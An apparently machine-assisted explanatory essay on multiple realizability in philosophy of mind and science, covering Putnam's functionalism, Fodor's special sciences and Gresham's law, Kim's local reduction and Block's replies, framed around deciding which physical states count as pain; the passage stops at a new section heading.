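# Multiple realizability: whether pain, person and other valued categories pick out a principled set of physical states

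## One category, many physical states

Multiple realizability is the thesis that one higher-level property can be realized by different physical states. Pain, for example, can be realized by one sort of brain state in a human, perhaps by something else in an octopus, and perhaps by electronic states in a machine. Hilary Putnam used the octopus to argue that pain is not a physical-chemical state of the brain in *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967. Jerry Fodor extended the idea to every science other than basic physics in *Special Sciences* (1974), with economics as a main example. The thesis became the best-known reason for denying that mental states are brain states. After more than fifty years of argument, there is still no end to new ideas about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*.

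The thesis raises a practical problem for someone who wants there to be less pain in the world. She can recognize ordinary cases of pain, such as a burned hand, a toothache, or a dog with a thorn in its paw. Suppose she then learns to describe the world as particles, with positions, motions and forces between them, and that this description leaves out nothing physical but does not contain the word "pain". If she still wants less pain, she has to be able to say which arrangements of particles are pain, including arrangements nobody has come across yet. The same problem arises for any valued category, meaning any category that someone's goals or ethics refer to, such as person or money. Does she have a principled way to identify the physical states that belong to the category, or is she deciding arbitrarily?

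### Some vocabulary, with corkscrews

A kind is a grouping whose members share enough that what one learns about some of them can be expected of the others. Someone who has opened bottles with three corkscrews has a fair idea what a fourth will do to a cork. Philosophers call such a category projectible, because its observed members support predictions about the unobserved ones. Many groupings are not projectible, such as Fodor's example of events in which something is transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. That class is clearly defined, but no science has a law about such events. Fodor takes the kinds of a science to be, roughly, the categories that figure in its laws, and he admits that this makes one murky notion depend on another. The phrase "share enough" in the definition above is not much clearer.

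A realizer is the physical state that, on a given occasion, makes it true that something has a higher-level property. For a corkscrew in a kitchen drawer, the realizer is its steel spiral, handle and hinged lever in their current arrangement. Philosophers still dispute what the realizing relation consists in, but Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives a reason to think that matching parts is not enough, since grains of sand can be paired with stars without realizing them.

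Corkscrews illustrate multiple realizability. A waiter's corkscrew levers the cork out against the rim of the bottle, and a winged one draws it up as the two arms go down, but both are corkscrews. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* discusses the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's example of two waiter's corkscrews that differ only in that one is steel and the other aluminium. Shapiro says this pair is not a case of multiple realization, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks, whereas the difference between lever and wings does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes the same restriction in its definition, which requires "relevantly different" realizers. Its example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite another structure, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Water, by contrast, is not multiply realized, since all water is H2O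 and all H2O is water.

Endicott makes the restriction more exact. A higher-level property F is variable in a minimal sense if there are two physical properties, G and H, that can each occur without the other and are each enough, as a matter of law, for F. The variability is deep if, in addition, no physical property K is present, as a matter of law, exactly when F is. It is easy to suggest a partial K for the steel and aluminium screws, since both metals are stiff enough to hold their shape in a cork. It is much harder to say whether pain has a K, and a good part of the literature is about that question. Variability also comes in degrees. Jade has just two realizers, the minerals jadeite and nephrite, while planets can consist of any minerals that will form a large, dense body in orbit.

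A functional role specifies a property by its typical causes, effects and links to other states. A corkscrew's role is to remove the cork from a bottle when someone turns it. Pain's role has more parts. Tissue damage typically causes pain, and pain typically causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for it to stop, crying out, and nursing the injured part.

A disjunctive property has the form "A or B or C". Here, the disjunction lists a category's realizers, such as waiter's corkscrew or winged corkscrew or whatever else pulls corks. Fodor's list for money includes strings of wampum, dollar bills and the signing of a cheque, and he calls any physical description that would cover all monetary exchanges "wildly disjunctive". Because "or" can join anything to anything, being able to write such a list does not by itself show that its members have something in common.

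A micro-configuration is a complete physical arrangement of a system at the finest level of description in use. If that level is atoms, a corkscrew's micro-configuration is where each of its atoms is and how it is moving. Moving one atom changes the micro-configuration but leaves the same corkscrew, so a corkscrew lying in a drawer goes through an enormous number of micro-configurations in an afternoon. A map is a rule that assigns each micro-configuration to a category of the coarser description, such as "corkscrew", "bent corkscrew" or "teaspoon".

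In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) defines multiple realizability formally. A function maps each possible world of the lower level to one of the higher level, and every higher-level world has at least one lower-level world mapped to it. Multiple realizability occurs when some higher-level world has more than one. The function partitions the lower-level worlds into cells, and worlds in the same cell have the same higher-level description. List maps whole worlds rather than single objects, which is safer, since a banknote is money partly because of things far from it.

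In these terms, the woman who wants less pain is looking for a set: all the micro-configurations that the right map sends to "pain". (A formal translation of her goal into the new description would need the same set.)

### Each pain, and pain in general

Even if every individual pain is a physical state, it doesn't follow that the category of pain picks out a principled set of physical states. Someone with a complete physics might therefore still not know what pain is.

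Token identity is the claim that each particular pain is some physical event. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, describe a version in which concrete mental events are identical with concrete neural events. Type identity is the claim that pain, the general property, is one physical type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with the row of numerals "1 1 2", which contains two types and three tokens.

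Type identity implies token identity, at least if every event consists in some individual's having some property at some time. Fodor reasons that two events are identical when the same individual has the same property at the same time, so if being in pain is a physical property, each instance of it is a physical event. Token identity does not imply type identity, as a counterexample from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* shows. Alexander's pains are firings of his C-fibres (the usual stand-in in this literature for whatever the human brain state turns out to be), while Madeleine's are firings of different fibres, Q-fibres. Every pain in the example is a physical event, so token identity is true. But identical properties necessarily belong to the same things, as having a mass of one kilogram and having a mass of 2.2 pounds do. If pain were C-fibre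 firing, Madeleine would have C-fibres firing whenever she was in pain, and she does not. By the same reasoning, Alexander's case shows that pain is not Q-fibre firing. Madeleine does not have to exist, because type identity is a claim about what is necessarily so, and the mere possibility of her is enough to refute it.

One reply is that pain is a physical type, namely C-fibre-or-Q-fibre firing. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc, but other philosophers have taken it seriously. Whether a disjunction can be a legitimate property is one of the main points on which the views differ.

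Knowing that every pain is physical helps the woman with the particle description less than it seems to. Strictly, it doesn't even guarantee that a map from physical states to pains exists. That also requires the assumption that no two worlds alike in every physical respect differ in who is in pain, which philosophers call the supervenience of pain on the physical. Most parties to this debate grant it, and then some set of micro-configurations is the right one. But that set exists in the same sense that there is a set of all the phones that will ring tomorrow, and knowing it exists doesn't tell her which configurations belong to it. Fodor says much the same about money. He argues that if physics covers every event, some physical predicate must be true of exactly the monetary exchanges, but only listing them all could convince anyone that it was the right predicate.

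### What would make the set principled

List argues that almost every set of possible micro-level worlds is one that no sentence picks out. If there are infinitely many such worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, but a language, whether English or the language of physics, has only as many sentences as there are natural numbers. So even if pain supervenes on the physical, we cannot assume that it has a physical description. The argument does not show that pain lacks one, because people did not pick the category at random from all the possible sets. They arrived at it by noticing something, and the question is whether what they noticed can serve as a rule.

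A set of micro-configurations is principled if a rule fixes it and settles new cases without anyone having to decide them one by one. The rule can be long, and it can refer to what a state does or how it came about instead of using the vocabulary of physics. It can probably leave some borderline cases vague, as most useful rules do. This test is deliberately weak. The rule "any system weighing more than a kilogram is in pain" passes it, but is absurd because it implies that a heavy anvil is in pain. A rule must therefore also get the clear cases right. It is harder to say what else should count in a rule's favour, and philosophers disagree about it.

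The test does exclude a bare list of past verdicts, which people often rely on. Suppose she has judged some micro-configurations to be pain or not pain, and k others are still undecided. Each undecided case could go either way, so 2^k complete lists agree with every verdict she has given. With ten undecided cases there are 1,024 such lists, and with fifty there are more than a quadrillion.

The lists split evenly on every undecided configuration, and this is more of a problem than how many lists there are. For any such configuration, the other k − 1 cases can go either way, so 2^(k−1) lists include it and 2^(k−1) leave it out. This is true whatever verdicts she has already given, and however many. Ruling on one more case halves the number of surviving lists, but those that remain still split evenly on every undecided case.

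The same result holds in machine learning. In the lecture slide *Unbiased Learner*, Vidal considers an algorithm that keeps every hypothesis compatible with the examples so far. If the hypotheses include every combination that can be built with "and", "or" and "not", the algorithm cannot generalize, because half the remaining hypotheses classify any unseen example as positive and half as negative. It would need to see every example to learn the concept. Generalizing requires restricting the hypotheses beforehand, and for pain, such a restriction amounts to a view about what pains have in common.

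Classifying a new physical configuration as pain because it resembles past cases requires a rule about which respects matter, since any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. Someone could instead decide each case as it comes up, without a rule. But then two people who agreed on every past case could disagree on the next one without either being mistaken, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there was something out there, pain, that both wanted less of.

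Four cases will recur. The first is a human who has just burned a hand. The second is an octopus with an injured arm. Octopus nervous systems evolved separately from ours. The third is an upload, a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its functional organization. The fourth is an alien that recoils from injury and tends its wounds much as people do, but whose internal wiring is different throughout.

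If she is sure only about the human, there are 2^3 = 8 ways to classify the other three, from "humans only" to "all four", including some that look silly, such as "human and alien but not octopus". Her verdict on the human is equally compatible with all eight, so any reason to reject the silly ones must come from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed five main sources for such a reason.

Functionalists count a configuration as pain if something in it has the typical causes and effects of pain, whatever that something consists of. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim look to the physical realizer, but relative to a type of structure, so pain in humans is one physical state and pain in octopuses may be another, each with its own rule. Sydney Shoemaker appeals to causal powers, the things a property enables its bearer to bring about or undergo in given circumstances. On his proposal, every realizer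 of pain has the powers that belong to pain along with many others, such as a firing C-fibre's power to send current to an electrode, an example mentioned in *The Subset View of Realization*. Another view takes pain to be a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and counts a configuration as pain when it has enough of those properties. On the remaining view, whether a state is pain depends on the history of selection or copying that explains why the state exists and so fixes what it is for.

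## Functional kinds without a common physics

Putnam treated "Is pain a brain state?" as an empirical question. In his view, people could know they were in pain without knowing anything about their brains even if pain were a brain state, just as they knew that stoves were hot before they knew about molecules. He argued only that the brain-state theory was less likely to be true than a rival.

### What the brain-state theorist has to find

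Putnam set out what the brain-state theory of pain requires. There must be a single physical-chemical state that the brain of every organism in pain is in, so the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of it. No physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may have a brain in that state. The laws of nature must also ensure that any extraterrestrial capable of pain could be in it, so a correlation that happened to hold only on Earth would not be enough.

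Putnam conceded that such a state might exist. The octopus eye and the mammalian eye evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have almost identical structures. Evolution might likewise have produced one physical correlate of pain everywhere. He called this an ambitious hypothesis, and the theorist needs one like it for every psychological state, because the theory is that all of them are brain states. The theory is therefore false if even one psychological predicate, such as "hungry", applies to both mammals and octopuses but has a different physical correlate in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a predicate exists.

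That is a good argument against a theory of all mental states, but a weaker one about pain. The woman who wants less pain in the world doesn't much care whether hunger has one physical correlate or several. On pain itself, Putnam only judged it unlikely that there is a single physical correlate, given how differently animals have evolved. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, complain that he never gives an example of two species that are in different physical states when they feel pain.

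### Putnam's rival hypothesis

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He spelled this out using a probabilistic automaton, a system whose current state and sensory input together fix the probabilities of its next state and of its motor outputs. A machine table lists these probabilities. A small table might have two states, "calm" and "guarding", and two inputs, "damage" and "no damage". One line might give a 0.9 probability that a calm system receiving the damage input goes into guarding. The table doesn't specify what calm and guarding consist of, so any two states that follow one another with the right probabilities fit it, whether they are states of neurons or of transistors.

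A true statement that a system has states related as some machine table lists is what Putnam calls a Description of that system. His hypothesis has four clauses:

1. All organisms capable of feeling pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, which means that it has the right kind of functional organization.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
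4. Each Description of that kind marks out certain sensory inputs as the pain inputs, and the organism is in pain exactly while it is receiving at least one of them.

Clause 1 excludes nothing, as Putnam admits, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so the table has to match states that really cause one another. Clause 3 is meant to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer. Clauses 2 and 4 specify most of what pain requires, and Putnam fills them in only roughly. The organism needs something like a preference ordering, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. Inputs from those sensors must rank very low among its preferences, but it will not always avoid them, since a cook may hold on to a hot pan because there is a toddler underneath.

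His evidence is that people identify hunger, thirst and pain in animals by behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it didn't seem to be trying to drink, or if drinking never satisfied it. Similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. So animals that people describe as thirsty will at least seem to have roughly similar functional organization.

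I think this point can be used on both sides of the argument, because animals that people picked out by behaviour are bound to resemble one another in behaviour. But Putnam did not identify pain with behaviour. He considers two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut, so that neither can react to anything. If only one has intact pain fibres, only that one feels pain. A machine table can represent this difference because it includes inputs and internal states as well as outputs.

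### Fodor's schema for reduction

Fodor took aim at a general thesis, that every special science reduces to physics. On the account he attacks, reducing a law of economics or psychology takes three further laws. Let S1 and S2 be kinds of the special science, P1 and P2 kinds of physics, and read the single arrow as "brings about":

- the special-science law: S1x → S2x
- two bridge laws: S1x ⇄ P1x and S2x ⇄ P2x
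- the physical law: P1x → P2x

The special-science law follows from the bridge laws and the physical law, because an S1 event is a P1 event, P1 events bring about P2 events, and a P2 event is an S2 event. Fodor reads the bridge laws as identities between events, so each S1 event is identical to some P1 event.

Fodor's test case is Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the better kind and spend the worse. Reducing the law to physics would require a physical kind that covers monetary exchanges, but Fodor expected to find only a wildly disjunctive list of physical descriptions. Even a complete list of actual exchanges would not be enough, because a bridge law, being a law, must also cover every possible monetary exchange. He adds that whether the exchanges have anything physical in common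 affects neither the truth of Gresham's law nor how well the evidence supports it.

Fodor argues that the list of physical realizers is not itself a physical kind, because joining laws with "or" does not always produce another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. But he doubts it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. He therefore lets bridge statements be disjunctive and gives up the claim that they are laws. Kim later turned this reasoning against Fodor, arguing that if the list is not a kind, neither is the category it matches.

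This change also explains why special-science laws have exceptions. If physics and the bridge laws have none, the old schema implies that economics and psychology have none either, which is false. On Fodor's revised picture, S1 has many realizers, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Most of them lead by physical law to some realizer of S2, but a few don't. Suppose that pain generally makes people guard the injured part. If a man with a painful arm injury also has a severed motor nerve, his physical state leads, by ordinary physics, to the arm hanging still. He is an exception to the psychological generalization but not to any physical law.

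A psychologist could get rid of the exceptions by dividing pain into pain-1, pain-2 and so on, one for each realizer. Fodor objects that this would leave no generalizations about pain to state. Similarly, an economics with a separate kind of money for each physical form money takes would avoid exceptions only by making no general claims. He concludes that the special sciences are right to keep the broad kind and accept the exceptions. The broad kind also suits the woman with the particle description, who wanted less pain, whatever its physical realizer.

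### Does Gresham's law hold only for metal?

Todorović and Bregant think Gresham's law was a bad example for Fodor to choose. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant opened a mint near that of her rival, the Count of Flanders, and had it strike coins that looked like his but contained slightly less metal. Most people could not tell the coins apart, but mint masters could, and they could profit by melting the Count's coins, restriking them as the Duchess's and keeping the leftover metal. Shells, paper and plastic cannot be melted and restruck, so Todorović and Bregant see no reason to expect the law to hold for them. If it holds only for metals, and metals share a physical description (free electrons in the outer shells of their atoms), then the law has a single physical realizer and is not a case of multiple realization.

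The history doesn't quite fit this. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, mentions that people in Germany hoarded gold in the 1920s after the government issued quantities of paper money. The bad money there was paper, and although the good money was metal, it is hard to see why it has to be. Imagine a prison where cigarettes are the currency and a stale one buys as much as a fresh one. The prisoners would presumably spend the stale ones and smoke the fresh ones. The effect depends on one kind of money being worth more in some other use than in payment, while people have to accept both at the same rate.

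Economic historians also emphasize that second condition. Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau (2005) report in *The Tale of Gresham's Law* that MacLeod, who named the law, explained it by government intervention in money. The encyclopedia article *Gresham's Law* likewise links it to good and bad coins having similar legal-tender status, enforced by real penalties. Neither "legal tender" nor "money" is a term of physics. Free electrons explain why silver conducts electricity, but not why people hoard it.

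Fodor wrote that anyone who doesn't like Gresham's law as an example could probably substitute any true generalization of a future economics. Todorović and Bregant also claim that he never explains why such laws have exceptions, but in the paper they criticize, he attributes the exceptions to stray realizers.

They do have a point that a law about a category may not hold for all its members. Fodor assumed, without checking, that a law about money would hold for everything that is money. Todorović and Bregant quote Dutu and colleagues, who observe that modern coins, bills and deposits have no intrinsic value, so Gresham's law may not apply to them. Similarly, a generalization about pain established in humans might not hold in octopuses, even if both feel pain, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

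Todorović and Bregant conclude that the categories of the special sciences exist but are arbitrary to varying degrees, because each one picks out an aspect of the world that suits some inquiry. This arbitrariness is less damaging than it sounds, because a rule that people adopted for a purpose can still settle new cases without anyone deciding them one by one.

### Physics plus probabilities

Fodor later admitted that his picture does not explain why all the particles involved move in ways that keep Gresham's law roughly true when money takes so many physical forms. Callender and Cohen (2010) call this the conspiracy problem in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, because it can look as if the particles had agreed on the outcome beforehand.

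Loewer (2011), in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics*, tries to solve it. He starts with an ice cube in a pail of warm water. The basic laws of motion permit the ice to melt, but they also permit it to grow while the water gets warmer, or the whole pail to disperse and form a cloud that looks like the Queen. Which of these happens depends on the exact positions and motions of the particles. So Loewer, following David Albert, adds two things to the laws of motion:

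- The universe began in a state of extremely low entropy.
- Every microscopic arrangement compatible with that beginning was equally probable.

Given the low-entropy beginning, the arrangements that lead to anything other than melting have a tiny share of the total probability. The low-entropy beginning is needed because the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. Without it, the same probabilities would imply that a half-melted ice cube had probably formed by itself out of warm water.

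Loewer conjectures that every special-science regularity follows in the same way. If someone introduces bad money into a setting with human societies, legal systems, markets and whatever else Gresham's law presupposes, the probability that people will hoard the good money is high. "At least, that is the claim", he writes. He gives no calculation, and nobody could carry one out for an economy.

Weslake, in *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, replies that physicists have tested these probabilities only on thermodynamics. The evidence would equally support replacing the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions that agree about heat and entropy and disagree about everything else, and that set would imply nothing definite about money. Weslake also doubts that high probability is the mark of a law. If the universe were rerun from the same beginning, there would probably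 be no economies, and so no Gresham's law. Loewer can avoid this by starting the calculation from a later state of the world, but then it is also highly probable that no sphere of gold is a mile across, which is true but not generally considered a law.

Callender and Cohen also think Loewer's assumptions are unrealistic. They prefer to let each science have its own laws, which are the generalizations in that science's vocabulary that best combine simplicity with informativeness.

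Even if Loewer is right, Fodor would have to give up only part of his view. Fodor seems to have held that special-science laws are something over and above physics, and the 2009 paper has a strong argument against that. Suppose two worlds have the same physical facts and laws, but Gresham's law is an extra law in only one of them. People hoard the same coins in both, and would still have done so if the government had acted differently, because physics settles that as well. The extra law therefore makes no difference to what people do or would have done. I can find no good answer to this in Fodor's paper, but the argument doesn't affect his claim about kinds. Loewer agrees that bridge laws of the old sort are hopeless and that the kinds of a special science need not be physical kinds.

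Loewer's imaginary calculator, a version of Laplace's demon, is useful for thinking about the woman with the particle description. It knows the laws of physics and the exact physical state of Germany in the 1920s, and it can work out where every atom of gold will go. But it need not know that gold coins are disappearing from circulation. To know that, it would also have to know which physical states realize which economic properties, which Loewer treats as further knowledge. His derivation of Gresham's law uses that knowledge too, since nobody can calculate the probability of hoarding given bad money without first identifying the physical states that are bad money. So even if the derivation succeeds, it relies on a mapping between the physical and economic descriptions and cannot provide one.

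### How finely to describe the role

Functionalism provides a rule for which micro-configurations count as pain. A micro-configuration counts if some states of the system are related to one another, and to its inputs and outputs, as the pain role requires, and if the system is currently receiving the right sort of input. It does not matter what the states consist of. Once someone has written the role down, the rule settles new cases without further decisions, but which micro-configurations count depends on how much detail the role includes.

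In the earlier two-state example, damage might send a calm human into guarding with probability 0.9 and a calm octopus with probability 0.8 (both numbers are invented). If pain requires exactly the human probabilities, the octopus feels none, and the same human probably feels none after a bad night's sleep, when the probabilities may differ slightly. A tolerance of 0.05 still excludes the octopus, but a tolerance of 0.15 includes it. Putnam wrote only that the probabilities should be similar "within wide and ill-defined limits".

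Each detail added to the functional role that defines pain rules out some of the physical configurations that could fill it and never lets new ones in. If the role is just "damage leads to withdrawal", a robot lawnmower that reverses when it hits a stone may well qualify. If the role specifies how every neuron responds to every other, only one particular person and exact functional copies of her can be in pain.

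Putnam eventually turned this problem against functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1988 that mental kinds are "computationally" as well as "compositionally" plastic, so two systems can share a mental state without sharing a computational state. This extends the octopus argument from physical states to computational ones. The functionalist has to find a machine table that fits everything in pain and nothing else, and that hypothesis becomes more ambitious as the table becomes more detailed.

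In 1967 Putnam hoped that psychology would settle how detailed a functional description should be. If psychologists found laws that held across species, they would need a common form for describing them all, and that form would show which organization a given state requires. Fodor's account of kinds suggests the same approach, because it ties kinds to laws. This narrows the options, since a role so detailed that it fits only one person supports no generalizations about anyone else.

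Appealing to laws probably doesn't single out one role, though, because laws can hold at several levels of detail. "Animals learn to avoid what has injured them" might be true of nearly every animal with a nervous system, while a generalization about dreading next week's dental appointment would cover far fewer. Each would pick out a different role, with a different set of physical configurations. A psychologist can use both and give the states different names, but someone who wants there to be less pain has to know which role she means by "pain".

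Functionalism lets her rule out four of the eight ways of classifying the octopus, the upload and the alien, provided that the functional role is no more detailed than the emulation. An upload by definition reproduces the functional organization of a human brain, so any such role that includes the human also includes the upload. (Putnam's own version is stricter, because he assumed that the physical make-up of the sense organs and motor organs is specified, and an upload without a body has neither.) Which of the other four classifications is right depends on how detailed the role is. The alien recoils from injury and tends its wounds, but it is wired differently throughout, so only a fairly coarse role will include it. To count the alien but not the lawnmower, she has to find a condition that the alien meets and the lawnmower doesn't, and she needs a reason to think that it matters to pain.

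## Kim's objection: no common physics, no single kind

Fodor held that pain is a kind but that the list of its physical realizers is not. Kim argues in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) that Fodor cannot hold both views, because something is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states on the list. He compares pain to jade, which people took for one mineral until it turned out to be two.

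Fodor could reply with his view that "it is a law that" does not let us swap one expression for an equivalent one, just as someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is. Kim responds that this only shows where the problem lies. It would also help Fodor if mixed lists had no place in laws and therefore no lawful match between pain and such a list could exist. But Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a reason to doubt that such a match is impossible. Suppose it is a law that metals expand when heated. Then every metal either expands when heated or consists of green cheese. That statement is not much of a law, but no metal can violate it while the laws of nature hold. The match between pain and its realizers needs only the same weak kind of necessity.

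Ned Block thinks Kim has found a real dilemma, which is more telling because Block sides with Fodor for much of the paper. If pain and the list of its physical realizers are both kinds, psychology may reduce to physics by way of the list. If neither is a kind, there is no general science of pain.

### The argument from causal powers

Kim also has a direct argument, which can do without jade:

1. A system is in a mental state exactly when it is in a suitable physical state, and the laws relating mental states hold because of the laws relating those physical states (the Physical Realization Thesis).
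2. Pain's realizers differ in their causal powers from one type of creature to another (Kim's reading of multiple realizability).
3. When a physical state P realizes pain on some occasion, that instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of P (the Causal Inheritance Principle).
4. Things belong to one scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers (the Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds).
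5. So pains with the same realizer belong to one kind, and pains with different realizers belong to different kinds.
6. So pain is not a single scientific kind. It splits into as many kinds as it has realizers.

Kim defends premise 3 by arguing that no serious physicalist would accept the consequences of denying it. If the pain of a burned hand could cause something that the underlying neural state could not, a new power would have appeared at the mental level, moving matter in ways that physics cannot account for. The premise covers only individual instances. Kim does not claim that pain in general has the powers of any one physical state, which would be impossible if pain is multiply realizable.

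The weak point is step 5. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock separates the modest claim that some causal kind groups pains by their realizers from the ambitious claim that every causal kind must. Kim's premises may well support the modest claim, but the conclusion that pain is no kind at all needs the ambitious one, which McClamrock thinks is false. The science of orbits classifies bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignores what they are made of. An icy comet can grow a tail near the sun and an iron asteroid can't, but they are the same kind of thing as far as orbits go.

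His other example is a variable in a running computer program. The variable may move to a new place in memory, move to disk or be compressed. Its physical forms typically share nothing that distinguishes them from the forms of other variables. Programmers still reason about variables, and nobody thinks a variable has powers beyond those of the hardware. Its kind is an abstract description of powers the hardware already has.

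I think McClamrock is right that step 5 doesn't follow. Premise 4 refers to similar causal powers, and similarity comes in degrees. Steel and aluminium corkscrews differ in their total powers, since only the steel one sticks to a magnet, and no two people's brains are exactly alike. If any difference in powers were enough to split a kind, human pain would not be a kind either. But McClamrock's reply shows only that pains could form a kind by sharing some abstract set of powers, not that they do. Shoemaker's account is based on the same idea. McClamrock also grants Kim that jade is not a single kind, so he accepts that some categories may fail to be kinds.

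### Is filling the role the same as being one of the fillers?

Kim has a separate argument against functionalists who take pain to be a second-order property, the property of having some property that fills a certain role, H. If exactly three physical properties fill H (Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles and Nm in Martians), then having a property that fills H is having Nh or Nr or Nm. Kim concludes that pain is this disjunctive property, so a functionalist cannot call the disjunction unacceptable while defending pain.

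This is wrong because two properties can belong to exactly the same things without being identical. Suppose the winning numbers in a lottery are 7, 12 and 40. Everyone with a winning ticket has 7, 12 or 40, and vice versa. But if the draw had gone differently, someone holding 7 could have lost. Having a winning ticket is therefore a different property from having 7, 12 or 40, since identical properties must belong to the same things in every possible circumstance. The argument against identifying pain with C-fibre firing used the same test.

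Which states fill H depends on the laws of nature. Block says that pain and its disjunction go together in every possible world compatible with our laws, and the argument gives no reason to extend this to worlds with other laws. Under other laws, Nh might make a creature calm, while a fourth state, N4, was caused by damage and made creatures cry out. A creature in N4 would then have a property that fills H but none of the three on the list, and a creature in Nh would have a property on the list but none that fills H. Adding N4 to the list would fix the first case but not the second.

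Kim could avoid this by holding that a property could not have had different causal powers, so that nothing under those other laws would count as Nh. That is a substantial further claim about properties. Or he could settle for a match that holds under the actual laws, which is all he asks for when he discusses reduction. That is enough for the woman with the particle description, because every system she will ever meet obeys our laws. But she can write the list only by checking each physical state against H, so her rule for new cases would still be H.

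### One bridge law per species

Kim thinks that psychology reduces to physical science piece by piece, through what he calls local reduction, so he does not conclude that it is like astrology. He argues that every creature with a mind belongs to some physical structure type, within which each mental state corresponds to one physical state. The bridge laws are therefore restricted to particular structure types. For example, if something is human, then it is in pain if and only if it is in physical state Nh.

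Suppose a psychologist has a law that pain causes anxiety, and wants to know whether the law reduces to physical laws in each of Kim's three species. Ah, Ar and Am are the realizers of anxiety in those species. The physical laws below are invented.

| Structure type | Restricted bridge laws | Physical law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | pain ⇄ Nh, anxiety ⇄ Ah | Nh → Ah | Pain causes anxiety in humans |
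| Reptiles | pain ⇄ Nr, anxiety ⇄ Ar | Nr → Ar | Pain causes anxiety in reptiles |
| Martians | pain ⇄ Nm, anxiety ⇄ Am | Nm → some other state | The law fails in Martians |

The human and reptile derivations have the same form but share no physical premise. If the Martian law had held too, it would have needed a third derivation. So the general law that pain causes anxiety is only a conjunction of local laws, and the failure of one conjunct has no bearing on the others.

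The bridge laws run in both directions. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer had required only that a realizer be sufficient for pain, which Kim thought too weak. An engineer who wants to build a system with a certain psychology has to control when each mental state occurs and when it doesn't, so she needs a physical state that is both necessary and sufficient for it in that system. A doctor who knows only that Nh is sufficient for pain can infer from Nh that a patient is in pain, but a drug that stops Nh might leave the patient in pain through some other state. Kim allows for such backup mechanisms by letting the physical side of a restricted bridge law be a disjunction.

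Even a species may be too broad a category, since people's brains differ and one person's brain changes with age and injury. Kim answers that neuroscientists would hardly look for the neural basis of pain in humans generally without good reason to think humans were alike in the relevant ways. If humans turned out not to be, he says, the structure types would be narrower, perhaps too narrow to be worth studying, but each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology.

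That may save the metaphysics, but it would not give the woman the rule she wants. Block follows the regress from human pain to Ned-pain and then to Ned-pain-now. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Endicott objects that with types this narrow, we are no longer reducing types, only identifying particular events. A bridge law that covers one man at one moment can't be applied to new cases. How far local reduction gives her principled sets therefore depends on how much physically similar creatures share.

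### What becomes of pain itself

Human pain reduces to Nh and Martian pain to Nm. Kim offers two accounts of what happens to pain without a qualifier.

Someone who accepts disjunctive properties can still treat pain as a property, Nh-or-Nr-or-Nm, that all pains share.

Someone who objects to such properties can say that there is a concept of pain but no corresponding property. Kim takes properties to be features of things in the world and part of its causal structure, whereas concepts are closer to the meanings of words. Socrates had the concept of water but not the concept of H2O, although being water and being H2O are arguably the same property. A concept can also lack a corresponding property. Most people agree that "good" means something, but philosophers still dispute whether there is a property of goodness. On this account, people apply "pain" by shared criteria, mostly functional ones,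 but no single property unites the cases.

Kim insists that this does not make pains unreal in the way witches are. Tables exist even though there are no laws about tables as such. Likewise, pains exist, and human pain and canine pain remain real properties, but "pain as such" is not one. He likes neither account, and calls them "a troubling set of choices". He wanted to find out what multiple realizability commits people to.

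Block had objected in 1980 that reducing pain species by species sidesteps the main question of what makes the pains of dogs and people all pains. Pereboom and Kornblith (1991) went further in *The metaphysics of irreducibility*, arguing that if pains in different species have nothing in common, the local reductionist has eliminated pain. Pober (2022) defends a reductive theory but still treats this as a problem to solve, which he calls the generality problem.

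Kim replies by asking why all pains must have something in common. People who think of pain as a raw feeling will say that all pains hurt. But they would reject physical reduction even if every creature in pain were in the same brain state, so their disagreement with him is not about multiple realizability. Functionalists can say only that all pains fit the description H, and Kim can say that too. If they object that H describes pain from the outside and ask what pains share intrinsically, they have no answer either.

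This works well against Fodor and Putnam but less well against Block, who doesn't believe that the concept of pain is functional. Block explains his dissatisfaction with an old advertising question that Fodor liked: what makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions? It is true by definition that champions eat it, but someone asking might have wanted to hear about the vitamins. Kim gives the first sort of answer about pain and thinks there is no answer of the second sort. Block finds it very tempting to believe that creatures with different physiologies share a property of pain, and says that Kim cannot in general be right. He then argues from other examples, setting consciousness aside so that his case doesn't rest on a controversial view of it. This leaves out what the woman who wants less pain cares about most, since she presumably wants less of it because it hurts.

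### Is a disjunction any use for explanation?

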